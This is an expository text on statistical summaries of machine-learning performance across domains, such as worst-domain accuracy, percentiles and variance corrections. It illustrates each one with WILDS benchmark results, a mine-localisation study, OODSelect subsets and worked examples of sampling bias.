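For toxic comments, Koh and colleagues use as their measure the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, each of which pairs an identity with a label, toxic or non-toxic. If the groups were split only by identity, two of them could have the same accuracy even though the classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments about one identity and missed abuse in comments about the other. One model, trained to balance its losses on toxic and non-toxic comments, was right on 90.4% of comments that mention Christians, the highest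 figure for any identity, but on only 69.2% of the toxic ones, the lowest accuracy in any of the 16 groups. Less than a tenth of the comments that mention Christians are toxic, so the toxic ones have little effect on the combined figure.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this metric has limitations. It treats a missed toxic comment and a wrongly flagged harmless one as equally bad, though a website might care more about one of these errors. Some groups may also be harder because human raters disagree more often about them. The minimum covers only groups large enough to measure. To get at least 500 toxic and 500 non-toxic comments for each identity, Koh and colleagues merged several smaller identities and left out comments about mental illness.

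For the Amazon reviews, the aim was consistent accuracy across users, since large differences between customers are a practical problem for a consumer product. There are many domains, and none of the test reviewers appear in the training data, so a percentile fits better than a minimum over a fixed list. Accuracy at the tenth percentile is 18 points below the average, which lets a developer see how much worse the model does for customers near the bottom. However, the model could do even worse for the 133 reviewers ranked below that point without lowering the tenth percentile.

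For wheat, Koh and colleagues average accuracy over sessions because the number of images varies so much between them. They considered using worst-session accuracy but rejected it because some sessions are harder than others. Results from their second detector, which trained on half of the images from the test sessions, support this reason. It reached 63.3% on average but only 34.7% in the harder Maricopa session, which still had the lowest accuracy of any session. The photos there have strong contrast, and leaves hide some of the wheat heads.

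### One test hospital

The tissue patches come from five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues use three for training, one for validation and one for testing. With only one test hospital, the domain average, the worst-domain accuracy and every percentile equal the average accuracy over that hospital's patches, which is the metric used.

The standard model averaged 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital over ten training runs. The validation figure is somewhat inflated because Koh and colleagues stopped each run when accuracy at that hospital was highest. They chose the test hospital because its patches looked most different from the rest. Accuracy there is a reasonable test of how a model handles an unusual site, but it doesn't estimate accuracy at a typical hospital and may not be the worst case.

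Averaging the accuracies at the two hospitals would give 77.6%, but this wouldn't help much, because one hospital influenced the choice of model, the other was chosen for being unusual, and the pair doesn't represent any population of hospitals. Koh and colleagues conclude that even testing at one outside hospital may not be enough, since the result depends so heavily on which hospital it is.

The low accuracy at the test hospital seems to reflect the shift more than the difficulty of the patches. Moving one of the hospital's ten slides into the training data raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. A hospital that can label a single slide might therefore get much higher accuracy than the benchmark figure, although this result comes from one slide at one site.

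### Stating the deployment before measuring

A researcher can also start from the deployment and define the measured quantity to match it. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that locates people in mines, where satellite navigation doesn't work. Ore deposits slightly distort the Earth's magnetic field, and a smartphone can record the pattern as someone walks. A neural network then predicts from the pattern which stretch of tunnel the person is in and which direction they are walking.

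Platte and colleagues follow the science of measurement, which expects a report to define the quantity measured, give reference levels and state the uncertainty. The first of their protocol's four stages uses a random split of the data and serves only as an upper limit. The next three add a phone absent from training, then a new person, and finally a gap in time. Random splits overestimated performance by 0.14 for a change of phone and by 0.41 for a change of person, on a scale from 0 to 1.

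In the last stage, they returned to a former silver mine after 34 months with a phone that hadn't existed when they trained the models, carried by someone who had contributed no training data. Only 42 of the 95 original location classes were still accessible, so they compared the results with guessing among 42. The main result was a precision of 0.39, or 16.5 times chance. If they had compared it with guessing among all 95, it would have been about 37 times chance.

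The 0.39 is a 5% quantile over 299 repeated trainings, not over domains. Platte and colleagues chose it because a mine operator would install one trained model and might get a bad one. In one setup, the repeated trainings split into a good and a bad cluster. The mean passed their test easily, but the 5% quantile was less than a tenth of chance level. An operator who saw only the mean would not know that some of the models were useless.

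This quantile doesn't measure how the system would do in another mine. Even within the same mine, the result varied by ±0.08 depending on which of the 42 classes were included. That is several times more than it varied between trainings, so the place mattered more than the training variation that the quantile covers. Platte and colleagues also applied their deployment rule to results they already had. Their work shows how to define a quantity for a particular use, but it doesn't test a rule fixed before the data came in.

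### Should the worst domain decide?

The case for reporting the worst domain is often called the maximin argument, since it favors the model whose minimum accuracy is highest. Developers rarely know what mixture of domains a model will face, but its accuracy on any mixture of the tested domains is at least the minimum. A simpler argument is that a patient at the worst hospital gets that hospital's accuracy, whatever share of all patients the hospital treats. The relevant mixture for that patient has all its weight on one domain.

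The main objection to worst-domain accuracy is that a single unusual domain determines the result. Eastwood and colleagues give an extreme example in which the task is to predict the results of laboratory tests on molecules, and each domain is a family of similar structures. Over 43,793 test domains, a standard model had a mean loss of 0.051 and a 0.99-quantile of 0.49, but its worst loss was 16.04, more than 300 times the mean. According to Koh and colleagues, each test family in this dataset contains just one molecule. The worst-domain loss is therefore the loss on one molecule out of tens of thousands, and much of it could be due to chance.

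Worst-domain accuracy also gives a weaker guarantee when the model will be used in new domains. The minimum over the tested hospitals is a lower limit only for mixtures of those hospitals, and accuracy at an untested one can be lower. Eastwood and colleagues point out that no method can ensure good performance on every possible domain without some restriction on how domains differ. The minimum also understates accuracy at the better tested hospitals.

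The objection is weaker when the domains are a fixed list than when they are a sample. The five world regions are a fixed list, and a developer who promises a global map can't dismiss Africa as an outlier. The same is true of the identities in the toxic comments. Reviewers, cameras and families of molecules are samples from much larger populations, so there is no particular reason to treat the worst one as representative. A percentile or the mean of the worst tenth is a better choice for them, though only that mean reflects how badly the model does on the very worst domains.

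To account for differences in difficulty, one can instead compare each domain's accuracy with what a model could achieve there. Koh and colleagues mention such a baseline as an option for the toxic comments, and applying it to their wheat results would change which session counts as worst. In the session with the lowest accuracy, one detector scored 18.7 points below another that had trained on images from that session. The gap was larger in six other sessions. It was largest, at 31.0 points, in the other Maricopa session, and next largest, at 24.4 points, in a Kansas session where accuracy was close to the average. The comparison requires labeled training images from every test session, which a developer preparing for unknown sites won't have.

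## Which summaries reveal a failing site, and what can all of them miss?

Suppose a hospital group uses a model at 50 sites of equal size, and the model is right 90% of the time at each of them. One site then buys a new scanner, and accuracy there falls to 40%. Pooled accuracy and the domain average both drop by one point, to 89%, and the tenth percentile stays at 90%. Worst-domain accuracy drops by 50 points, and the standard deviation across sites rises from 0 to 7 points.

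### One failing site among fifty

In that example the failing site has 2% of the examples. The table repeats the calculation for a site with 10% of them and for one with 0.2%:

| Summary | Before | Site has 2% | Site has 10% | Site has 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy | 90% | 89.0% | 85.0% | 89.9% |
| Domain-averaged accuracy | 90% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Tenth-percentile accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
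| Mean of the worst tenth | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-domain accuracy | 90% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Standard deviation | 0 points | 7.0 points | 7.0 points | 7.0 points |

Only pooled accuracy depends on the size of the site. It falls in proportion to the number of patients affected, so a failure at a small clinic barely changes it.

If accuracy falls by δ at a site with a share w of the examples, pooled accuracy falls by w·δ and the domain average by δ/D, where D is the number of sites. If all sites had the same accuracy beforehand, the standard deviation rises from zero to δ·√(D − 1)/D, or roughly δ/√D. As sites are added, this increase shrinks more slowly than the drop in the domain average. With 500 sites, a 50-point drop at one of them would lower the domain average by 0.1 points and raise the standard deviation to 2.2 points.

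The nearest-rank tenth percentile of 50 sites is the fifth-lowest accuracy, so four sites can fail completely without changing it. If a fifth site falls to 40%, so does the tenth percentile. With linear interpolation, the tenth percentile is 85% after the fifth failure and 40% after the sixth.

Accuracy already differs between real sites, which makes a new failure harder to see in the standard deviation. The wheat detector's accuracies had a standard deviation of 16.4 points. If 50 sites varied that much, a 50-point fall at a site of average accuracy would raise the standard deviation only to 17.8.

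Worst-domain accuracy can also miss a failing site, because a site has no effect on it until that site becomes the worst. For example, the toxicity classifier with balanced losses had a worst-group accuracy of 69.2%, and Koh and colleagues report that the same model was right on 90.0% of harmless comments that mention women. If accuracy on those comments fell by 20 points, worst-group accuracy would stay the same, but average accuracy would fall by about two points because the comments make up 10.6% of the test set.

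### Why a site scores low

A low score at a site doesn't show why the model does poorly there. The model may have been trained on too little data like the site's, the site's examples may be harder, or the inputs may not contain enough information for anyone to get the answer right. Labeling data from the site helps in the first case but may waste money in the others.

One way to find out is to train on data from the site. Ideally, a researcher would train a second model only on the test distribution, with as many examples as the original model had, and compare the two on the same test data. None of the WILDS datasets has enough labeled data from the test domains for this. Where they could, Koh and colleagues instead mixed some data from the test domains into the training set and kept its total size about the same. In this "mixed-to-test" comparison, the second model has to fit both distributions,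 so it may score lower than one trained only on the test distribution.

For the wheat detector, they moved half of the images from each test session into the training set. These are the results for seven of the 21 sessions:

| Session | Place | Trained only in Europe | Trained partly on the session | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terraref_2 | Maricopa | 16.0% | 34.7% | 18.7 |
| Terraref_1 | Maricopa | 17.9% | 48.9% | 31.0 |
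| KSU_4 | Kansas | 48.7% | 68.3% | 19.6 |
| KSU_3 | Kansas | 48.9% | 73.3% | 24.4 |
| KSU_2 | Kansas | 52.7% | 73.6% | 20.9 |
| KSU_1 | Kansas | 53.2% | 73.5% | 20.3 |
| Usask_1 | Saskatoon | 77.1% | 78.3% | 1.2 |

The four Kansas sessions each gain about 20 points and end up above the new average of 63.3%. Most of their apparent weakness came from a lack of similar training images. The sessions differ mainly in the wheat's growth stage, but their accuracies are similar both before and after the gain, so Koh and colleagues doubt that growth stage explains the drop. Location matters more, and wheat variety and sensor vary with it.

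The Maricopa sessions gain about as much or more, but a breeder there who labeled local images would still have a detector that scores below 50%. The low scores therefore have two causes, the lack of local training images and the difficulty of the sessions themselves, and worst-session accuracy combines them in one number.

The full list of sessions shows that most of the gap between the average session and the worst one remains even when the detector has trained on images from both. Worst-session accuracy rises from 16.0% to 34.7%, but it is still 28.6 points below the average, compared with 33.6 before. The standard deviation falls only from 16.4 to 12.3 points.

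For the satellite images, newer training data raised worst-region accuracy more than average accuracy. When half of the training images were from 2013 or later, worst-region accuracy on the later test images rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, while average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 57.4%. Much of the low worst-region score was therefore due to the shift between training and test images.

The worst region can also change from one test set to another. The original model was least accurate in Europe on images from before 2013 and in Africa on the later ones. Worst-region accuracy fell by 26.0 points between the two sets, but accuracy in Africa fell by 36.8 points. A developer who compared only the minimums would underestimate that drop.

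### A disparity that more data did not reduce

Koh and colleagues also examined a dataset they left out of the benchmark, New York police records of pedestrians whom officers stopped on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. Officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of the stops. A logistic regression model, which weighs and adds up the inputs, predicts whether a person has a weapon from facts an officer could observe before the stop. The researchers trained it on stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on those from the following two years.

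When the model's threshold was set to flag 60% of all the people who had weapons, its precision, the fraction of flagged people who had a weapon, was 0.362 for white pedestrians, 0.183 for Hispanic pedestrians and 0.135 for Black pedestrians. Among the boroughs, precision ranged from 0.075 in the Bronx to 0.224 in Manhattan.

Training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not improve the model's precision for them, which suggests that its poor performance on this group did not come from learning mostly from other people. With training sets of equal size, precision went from 0.135 to 0.131. Training only on stops in the Bronx changed precision there from 0.075 to 0.074. Scarce data was already an unlikely explanation because more than 90% of the stops were of Black or Hispanic pedestrians.

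Koh and colleagues conclude that the prediction is noisier for some groups and that the model might need other inputs to do better. Precision also depends on what share of the people stopped in each group have weapons. If police stop Black pedestrians on weaker grounds, a smaller share of those stops will turn up a weapon, and precision will be lower for almost any model. The experiment used one simple type of model, so a more flexible one might still gain from the extra data. But the experiment does show that a large disparity between groups can exist even when the worst-served group isn't short of training examples.

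### Published gaps that change the summary

The main results table in WILDS gives the difference between ID and OOD performance for each dataset. The two figures in a row don't always use the same summary:

| Dataset | ID | OOD | Gap | What the comparison changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | Test cameras |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 | Test hospital |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 | Training data |
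| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 | Random split instead of new molecule families |
| GlobalWheat | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 | Training data |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 | Average to worst group |
| FMoW | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 | Training data |
| PovertyMap | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Training data |
| Amazon | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 | Average to tenth percentile |
| Py150 (code completion) | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 | Test repositories |

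The gap for the toxic comments is between an average and a minimum, and the Amazon gap is similarly between an average and a tenth percentile. The tenth percentile is normally below the average whenever accuracy differs between reviewers, so a model that did equally well on familiar and new reviewers would still show a gap.

The wheat results allow a rough estimate of how much a change of summary can contribute, because both detectors have an accuracy for every session. If the benchmark had compared the ID average with the OOD worst session, the gap would have been 47.3 points instead of 13.7. It splits into two parts:

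ID average − OOD worst = (ID average − ID worst) + (ID worst − OOD worst)

For wheat, the gap is 47.3 (28.6 + 18.7), and about 60% of it would exist even for the detector trained on the test sessions.

The comparison for toxic comments can be defended because Koh and colleagues treat it as a subpopulation shift, in which the test distribution of interest is the worst group itself. On a website where every comment belonged to that group, the model's accuracy would be about 56%. But the 36.2-point gap doesn't measure how much better a model could do on the group with suitable training. The groups are too small to find out. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the training data.

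Part of the gap is avoidable, though. Retraining the classifier with toxic and non-toxic comments in equal proportions raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. Differences in difficulty can't explain those 13 points, but they may explain some of the remaining gap to the average.

In the Amazon reviews, some people may write text that is a poor guide to the stars they give, and sampling error also widens the spread in accuracy across reviewers. A cleaner comparison would use the tenth percentile for both new reviewers and reviewers in the training set. The benchmark allows this because it includes held-back reviews from the training reviewers, with the same number per reviewer as for the new ones.

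### Failures inside the named domains

All of these summaries start from one accuracy per domain, so none of them can show a failure that the domains share. Suppose a tenth of the patients at each of the 50 hospitals in the earlier example have a chest drain, and the model is right on 45% of them and 95% of everyone else. Accuracy is then 90% at every hospital, so the average, the minimum and the tenth percentile are all 90% and the standard deviation is zero, even though the model is wrong on most patients with a chest drain.

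A similar but smaller effect occurs in code completion, where the domains are code repositories. The model predicts the next token, a short piece of code such as a name or a bracket. In new repositories, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 69.6% on all tokens, and from 75.4% to 67.9% on the names of classes and methods. These names are only about 12% of the tokens, and the overall figure hides part of their drop because it also counts punctuation and keywords that look the same everywhere. Averaging over repositories, or taking the worst one, would still mix the names with these other tokens.

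A developer who knows which attribute matters can split the data by it. The groups for toxic comments do this by combining identity with label, but further splits soon leave too few comments in each group. The smallest of the 16 groups has 520 test comments, and it already merges Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religious identities. A classifier could do badly on comments about one of these without lowering the group's accuracy much. Failures on comments that mention two identities could also go unnoticed. Koh and colleagues say that such combinations are too rare in the dataset to measure reliably, and suggest generating test comments from templates.

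### Searching for failures nobody has named

Several older tools look for groups on which a model does badly, but they need labeled attributes to define the groups. OODSelect (Salaudeen et al.) searches for test examples on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse, and it needs only the correct labels and a large collection of models.

They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The image models ranged from AlexNet, a network from 2012, to recent vision transformers. Each model has an ID accuracy and a row of ones and zeros that records which OOD examples it classified correctly. For a chosen subset size S, the procedure gives every example j a value s_j, which is 1 if the example is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, and solves

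minimize corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the subset), with Σ_j s_j = S

where the correlation is taken across models, after the probit transform. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, add a penalty λ·(S − Σ_j s_j)² for missing the target size, and improve the values step by step with gradient descent. This doesn't guarantee the best subset, and a subset with a negative correlation may not exist.

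They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset they report for each test set. The last column uses rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few extreme models because it depends only on the models' order.

| OOD test set | Examples | Reversed subset | Share | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
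| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue patches, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photos of objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue patches, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
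| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

These values come from the paper's detailed results, but its main figure gives −0.60 instead of −0.46 for the 55,000 X-rays. Each row describes a single OOD domain, such as one hospital or one camera location, so every summary over domains would use only one accuracy for that domain.

Better models can do worse on such a subset overall even if they do worse on only a minority of its examples. Before the probit transform, the covariance between ID accuracy and accuracy on a subset is the average of the covariances for its individual examples, so a minority of strongly negative examples can outweigh many mildly positive ones. Suppose 20 images out of 100 have a covariance of −2 each and 57 have +0.6 each. Those 77 images form a subset with a negative total, yet better models do worse on only 20 of them. The result for 55,000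 X-rays therefore doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients.

On a subset of 30,000 X-ray images, 42% of the test set, both correlations are −0.99. At 60,000 images, the ordinary correlation is already close to zero.

### Could the subsets simply be selected to fail?

Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models that they hadn't used to choose it. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to pick the best configuration and 20% to calculate the final correlations. A pattern that depended on quirks of particular models would mostly disappear in that final 20%. For the X-rays, they also chose the subset using some architecture families and tested it on others. The correlation weakened but stayed negative.

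The random subsets kept a positive correlation, which rules out only the smaller number of examples as the cause of the reversal. A stricter control used the examples that the most models got wrong. These should give similar results to the searched subset if the search had merely found hard or mislabeled images. The correlation was 0.08 on the 25,000 most misclassified X-rays and −0.98 on a searched subset of the same size.

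This control works less well for small subsets. For subsets of up to 1,000 X-rays, the correlation is 0.00, probably because every model is wrong on every image, which leaves no variation to correlate. At hospital 5, the 2,500 most misclassified patches gave a correlation of −0.48, not far from the −0.61 found by the search, so difficulty may explain much of the correlation in the small subsets there.

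Wrong labels are a harder problem. A good model disagrees with a wrong label more often than a poor one does, so mislabeled images would produce a negative correlation in held-out models too. But when Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which connect images with text and had no specific training for these tasks, accuracy on the selected X-rays rose with accuracy on the ID data, with a correlation of 0.94. This counts against mislabeling as the explanation, because wrong labels should have lowered the better models' scores. The evidence is indirect, since the models may have seen the public datasets before or may differ mainly in how readily they report a finding.

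Salaudeen and colleagues used rank correlation to check the effect of outliers, and they say it leaves their conclusions unchanged. This holds for the X-rays and the toxic comments. But for hospital 5 and the sketches, the rank correlation on the largest subset is positive, so a few extreme models probably cause the reversal there. At hospital 5, the largest subset with a clearly negative rank correlation has 15,000 patches, about a tenth of the test set.

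All of these checks hold out models rather than examples. The procedure returns a list of images but no rule for deciding whether a new patient belongs with them. A hospital therefore can't tell from the list how many of next year's patients will be affected.

A useful description of the selected images is hard to get. Among the selected X-rays, 68% had a label for a less common condition of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the whole test set. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed, but all these differences are too small to identify the subset. Picking the images least like the training data didn't work either, and often gave a positive correlation. For datasets without such records, the descriptions came from language models. Those for the camera traps included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible, but those for photos of birds, cars, chairs,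 dogs and people included "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues call these results inconsistent.

There is strong evidence that a single OOD accuracy can hide a reversal, but weaker evidence on how common large reversals are. Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of the abstract that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of aggregation, but in the conference proceedings they write "can be", which fits the results better. Accuracy also varies across the subsets, with some models near or below chance on the selected camera-trap photos but all of them above chance on the tissue patches. Salaudeen and colleagues have released the subsets and recommend using the large ones as separate test sets, so a developer with only one model could measure its accuracy on them directly.

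## How much of a low worst-domain or percentile score is chance?

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time at each of 100 sites, and a developer tests it on 50 examples per site. Some samples will happen to be harder than others, so the lowest measured accuracy will be about 66% on average. Worst-domain accuracy would then make the model seem to fail at one site when it is equally accurate at all of them. Chance also lowers the tenth percentile and widens the spread between domains, though by different amounts.

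### Why the minimum comes out too low

Let μ_d be the true accuracy in domain d, meaning the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited number of examples from it, and let a_d be the measured accuracy. On average, a_d equals μ_d. But the lowest measured accuracy is never higher than a_d for any domain, so its average can't be higher than any of the true accuracies:

E[min_d a_d] ≤ min_d μ_d

The two sides are equal only if the same domain always comes last. Otherwise, the lowest domain is lowest partly because of bad luck, and good luck in the other domains doesn't offset it.

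The size of the bias depends on the number of domains and on the standard error of each accuracy, which is √(μ(1 − μ)/n) for n test examples. With a true accuracy of 80% and 50 examples, the standard error is 5.7 points. The lowest of 10 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is 2.51 below. The expected worst score is therefore about 71% with 10 domains and 66% with 100. The table gives the expected worst score for other sizes, always with a true accuracy of 80% in every domain:

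| Test examples per domain | Standard error | 5 domains | 10 domains | 100 domains | 1,000 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 73.4% | 71.3% | 65.8% | 61.7% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 76.7% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| 800 | 1.4 points | 78.4% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 75.4% |

These figures use the normal approximation. The exact binomial calculation gives slightly lower values, about a point lower for 100 domains of 50 examples.

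Worst-domain scores from benchmarks with different numbers or sizes of domains are therefore not comparable. The same model has an expected score of 78% on a benchmark with 10 domains of 800 examples each and 66% on one with 100 domains of 50. Adding domains to a benchmark also tends to lower every model's worst-domain score, even if the new domains are no harder than the old ones.

The bias is largest when the domains are about equally hard. If one of the 100 domains had a true accuracy of 60%, the expected worst score would be about 59%, a point too low, and that domain would have the lowest score about four times in five. Worst-domain accuracy therefore measures a large failure fairly well, but a moderately low score may be mostly due to chance.

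### A binomial baseline for Amazon and Yelp

Chance lowers the tenth percentile by about 1.28 standard errors when all domains are equally hard. This drop hardly changes as the number of domains grows, unlike the bias of the minimum, but it depends on how many examples each domain has.

Koh and colleagues calculated how much of the variation between Amazon reviewers chance could explain. Their baseline gives every reviewer the same probability of a correct prediction, equal to the model's average accuracy, and draws each reviewer's number of correct predictions from a binomial distribution. They did the same for reviews from Yelp, a site where people rate businesses:

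| | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Test reviewers | 1,334 | 1,600 |
| Reviews per test reviewer | 75 | 25 |
| Average accuracy | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| Tenth percentile expected from chance | 65.4% | 60.1% |
| Measured tenth percentile | 53.8% | 56.0% |

Chance explains more of the gap between the average and the tenth percentile on Yelp than on Amazon. The tenth percentile is 15.5 points below the average on Yelp, where chance alone would produce a gap of 11.4 points, and 18.1 points below it on Amazon, where chance alone would produce a gap of 6.5. With 25 reviews, a reviewer's accuracy can change only in steps of four points, so the tenth percentile measured on Yelp, 56.0%, is one correct prediction below the 60% expected from chance. All four Yelp evaluation sets gave 56.0%, although their average accuracies ranged from 70.5% to 71.5%. Koh and colleagues call the variation on Yelp modest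 and left the dataset out of their benchmark.

The gap due to chance can't simply be subtracted from the measured gap, because variances add up and percentiles don't. If accuracies are roughly normal, a gap of 18.1 points on Amazon corresponds to a standard deviation of 14.1 points. Sampling error accounts for 5.2 points of standard deviation, which leaves

√(14.1² − 5.2²) ≈ 13.1 points

of real variation and a true tenth percentile of about 55%. The same calculation for Yelp gives about 61%. Chance therefore lowers the tenth percentile by about one point on Amazon and five on Yelp. These are rough estimates, since the accuracies are not exactly normal and the steps on Yelp are so large.

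If all 1,334 Amazon reviewers were equally hard, the lowest accuracy for any reviewer would be a little above 50%. The measured minimum of 12.0% (9 correct predictions out of 75) is far too low to be due to chance.

### When a worst-camera score is meaningless

Worst-domain accuracy is harder to interpret when domains differ greatly in size. In the wildlife dataset, where cameras have between 1 and 8,494 photos, a camera with one photo can only score 0% or 100%. The standard model is right on 71.6% of photos from new cameras, so it has a 28% chance of getting such a photo wrong. Worst-camera accuracy would then be 0%, however well the model did on the other cameras. If the test set contained five one-photo cameras, the chance that at least one would score 0% would be 81%.

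At the same average accuracy, the standard error is 3.2 points for a camera with the median number of photos, 194, and 0.5 points for the camera with the most. Both figures hold only if the photos are independent, but camera traps take them in short bursts. If the 194 photos came from 20 bursts, and the photos within each burst were nearly identical, the standard error would be about 10 points.

Chance comes from training as well as from the number of test examples, because the model changes from one training run to the next. In the two smallest wheat sessions, with seven and eight images, the detector's accuracy had standard deviations of 10.0 and 14.4 points over three runs, compared with 0.7 to 4.3 points in the other sessions. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the many images without wheat. In the session with eight images, a false box on an image without wheat lowers accuracy by 12.5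 points. More training runs would give a steadier average but wouldn't show whether eight images represent the session well.

Taking the minimum over classes causes the same problem when a class is small. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) examines a dataset of financial text in which one class has only two examples. Labeling one more of them correctly raises accuracy for that class by 50 points, and this largely determines how models compare on worst-class accuracy. The paper concludes that worst-class accuracy on this dataset can't be distinguished from sampling noise.

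### Larger groups for the toxic comments

For the toxic comments, Koh and colleagues dealt with the problem mainly by enlarging the groups. They tripled the original test set by moving articles into it from the training data, so that they could measure worst-group accuracy better. The standard model was right on 57.4% of the 520 comments in the smallest group, with a standard error of 2.2 points. With a third as many comments, the standard error would have been 3.8 points.

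Merging small identities had the same purpose. Accuracy seemed higher on mental illness, the identity they dropped, than on the others, so dropping it probably didn't raise the minimum. They also averaged over five training runs instead of the usual three. The standard model's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across runs, so the extra runs help, but they don't reduce the sampling error because every run uses the same test comments.

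With groups this large, chance can't explain the model's worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. If its true accuracy were 92.2% in all 16 groups, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 90%.

### Worst-group accuracy as the number of groups grows

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, studied what happens when a test has many more groups. They used software to redraw photos of subjects such as birds, plants and aircraft in different visual styles, including Chinese painting and autumn leaves. Each group is one combination of subject class and style, so K classes and K styles give K² groups.

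In the training data, each class appears mostly in one style, so a model can learn to rely on the style instead of the subject. The validation and test sets are balanced. These are the test results for a method that trains on equal numbers of images from every group, with its settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on the validation set:

| Images | 4 groups | 16 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
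| Aircraft | 52.6% | 69.4% | 21.5% |
| Birds | 84.2% | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| Dogs | 46.5% | 50.1% | 34.9% |
| Plants | 78.6% | 83.2% | 59.5% |
| Satellite and aerial views | 67.0% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Textures | 54.3% | 33.3% | 4.3% |

Each figure is an average over ten selections of classes and styles, with five training runs for each. Worst-group accuracy rose on four of the six datasets when the number of groups went from 4 to 16, but fell on all six when it went from 16 to 64. Other things change along with the number of groups. A model with 64 groups has to tell eight classes apart instead of four, and it sees more styles in training, which Mussard and colleagues think may make it rely less on any one style.

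They explain the fall with a simple model in which the measured accuracies of G groups are independent draws from one distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected minimum is then

E[min] ≈ μ − σ · √(2 ln G)

Mussard and colleagues write this as an equality, but it is an approximation that assumes normal draws and many groups. It overstates the fall for the number of groups in most benchmarks. In the earlier example of domains with 80% accuracy, it gives 68% instead of 71% for 10 domains, and 63% instead of 66% for 100.

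The σ in this formula also combines sampling error with real differences between groups. More test images would reduce the sampling error, but a larger set of groups is more likely to contain one that is really hard, and a lower minimum is then correct. The texture result probably includes such groups. A texture group has at most about 36 test images, and if every group had a true accuracy of 50%, the lowest of 64 would be about 30%, much higher than the measured 4.3%.

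As an alternative, Mussard and colleagues propose top-M worst-group accuracy, the mean accuracy of the M worst groups:

top-M accuracy = (1/M) · Σ_{i=1}^{M} a_(i)

When M = 1, it is worst-group accuracy, and when M equals the number of groups, it is the average over groups. They use M = 3 to choose between models, but still compare the final models by worst-group accuracy. Besides the objection that one unusual group can decide the minimum, they argue that a minimum near zero no longer distinguishes between models that differ in most other groups.

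### Chance also widens the spread

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that chance inflates common measures of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group. For the variance, they give an exact formula. If σ_d is the standard error in domain d, and the variance uses D − 1 in the denominator, then

E[measured variance] = true variance + (1/D) · Σ_d σ_d²

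If every domain has a true accuracy of 80% and 50 test examples, the true variance across domains is zero, but the standard deviation of the measured accuracies will be about 5.7 points. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance corrects for this. If the result is negative, researchers usually replace it with zero. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) traces the correction to Cochran in 1954.

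Bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing a test set from the original one, doesn't remove the bias, because each redrawn set adds new sampling error to the error already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both. They applied this correction to the Adult dataset of personal incomes, where some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 people. Differences in model performance between groups were statistically significant under the uncorrected measures but not under the corrected one. The model may still perform better for some groups than others, but these data are too noisy to show it.

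### Four remedies and a small clinic

Any remedy for chance can also hide a real failure. Suppose a model is right on 90% of patients at 49 hospitals with 500 test patients each, but on only 4 of the 10 test patients at a small clinic. If its true accuracy at the clinic were 90%, the probability of four or fewer correct results would be about 1 in 7,000. The clinic almost certainly has a real problem. These are the results with each remedy:

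| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| None (worst-domain accuracy) | 40% |
| Leave out sites with fewer than 50 patients | 90% |
| 95% confidence interval, adjusted for 50 sites | 9.5% to 80.9% |
| Shrinkage towards the mean | 85.5% |
| Mean of the worst three sites | 73.3% |

Excluding domains below a minimum sample size prevents tiny domains from deciding the score, but it also completely hides a failure at the clinic. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing performance across patient groups, lets the user choose the minimum. A minimum of 200 photos would exclude more than half of the wildlife cameras. Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups can further marginalize people who are already marginalized. A developer who sets a minimum could report how many sites it excludes and the pooled accuracy on those sites' examples, which would reveal a failure that many small sites share.

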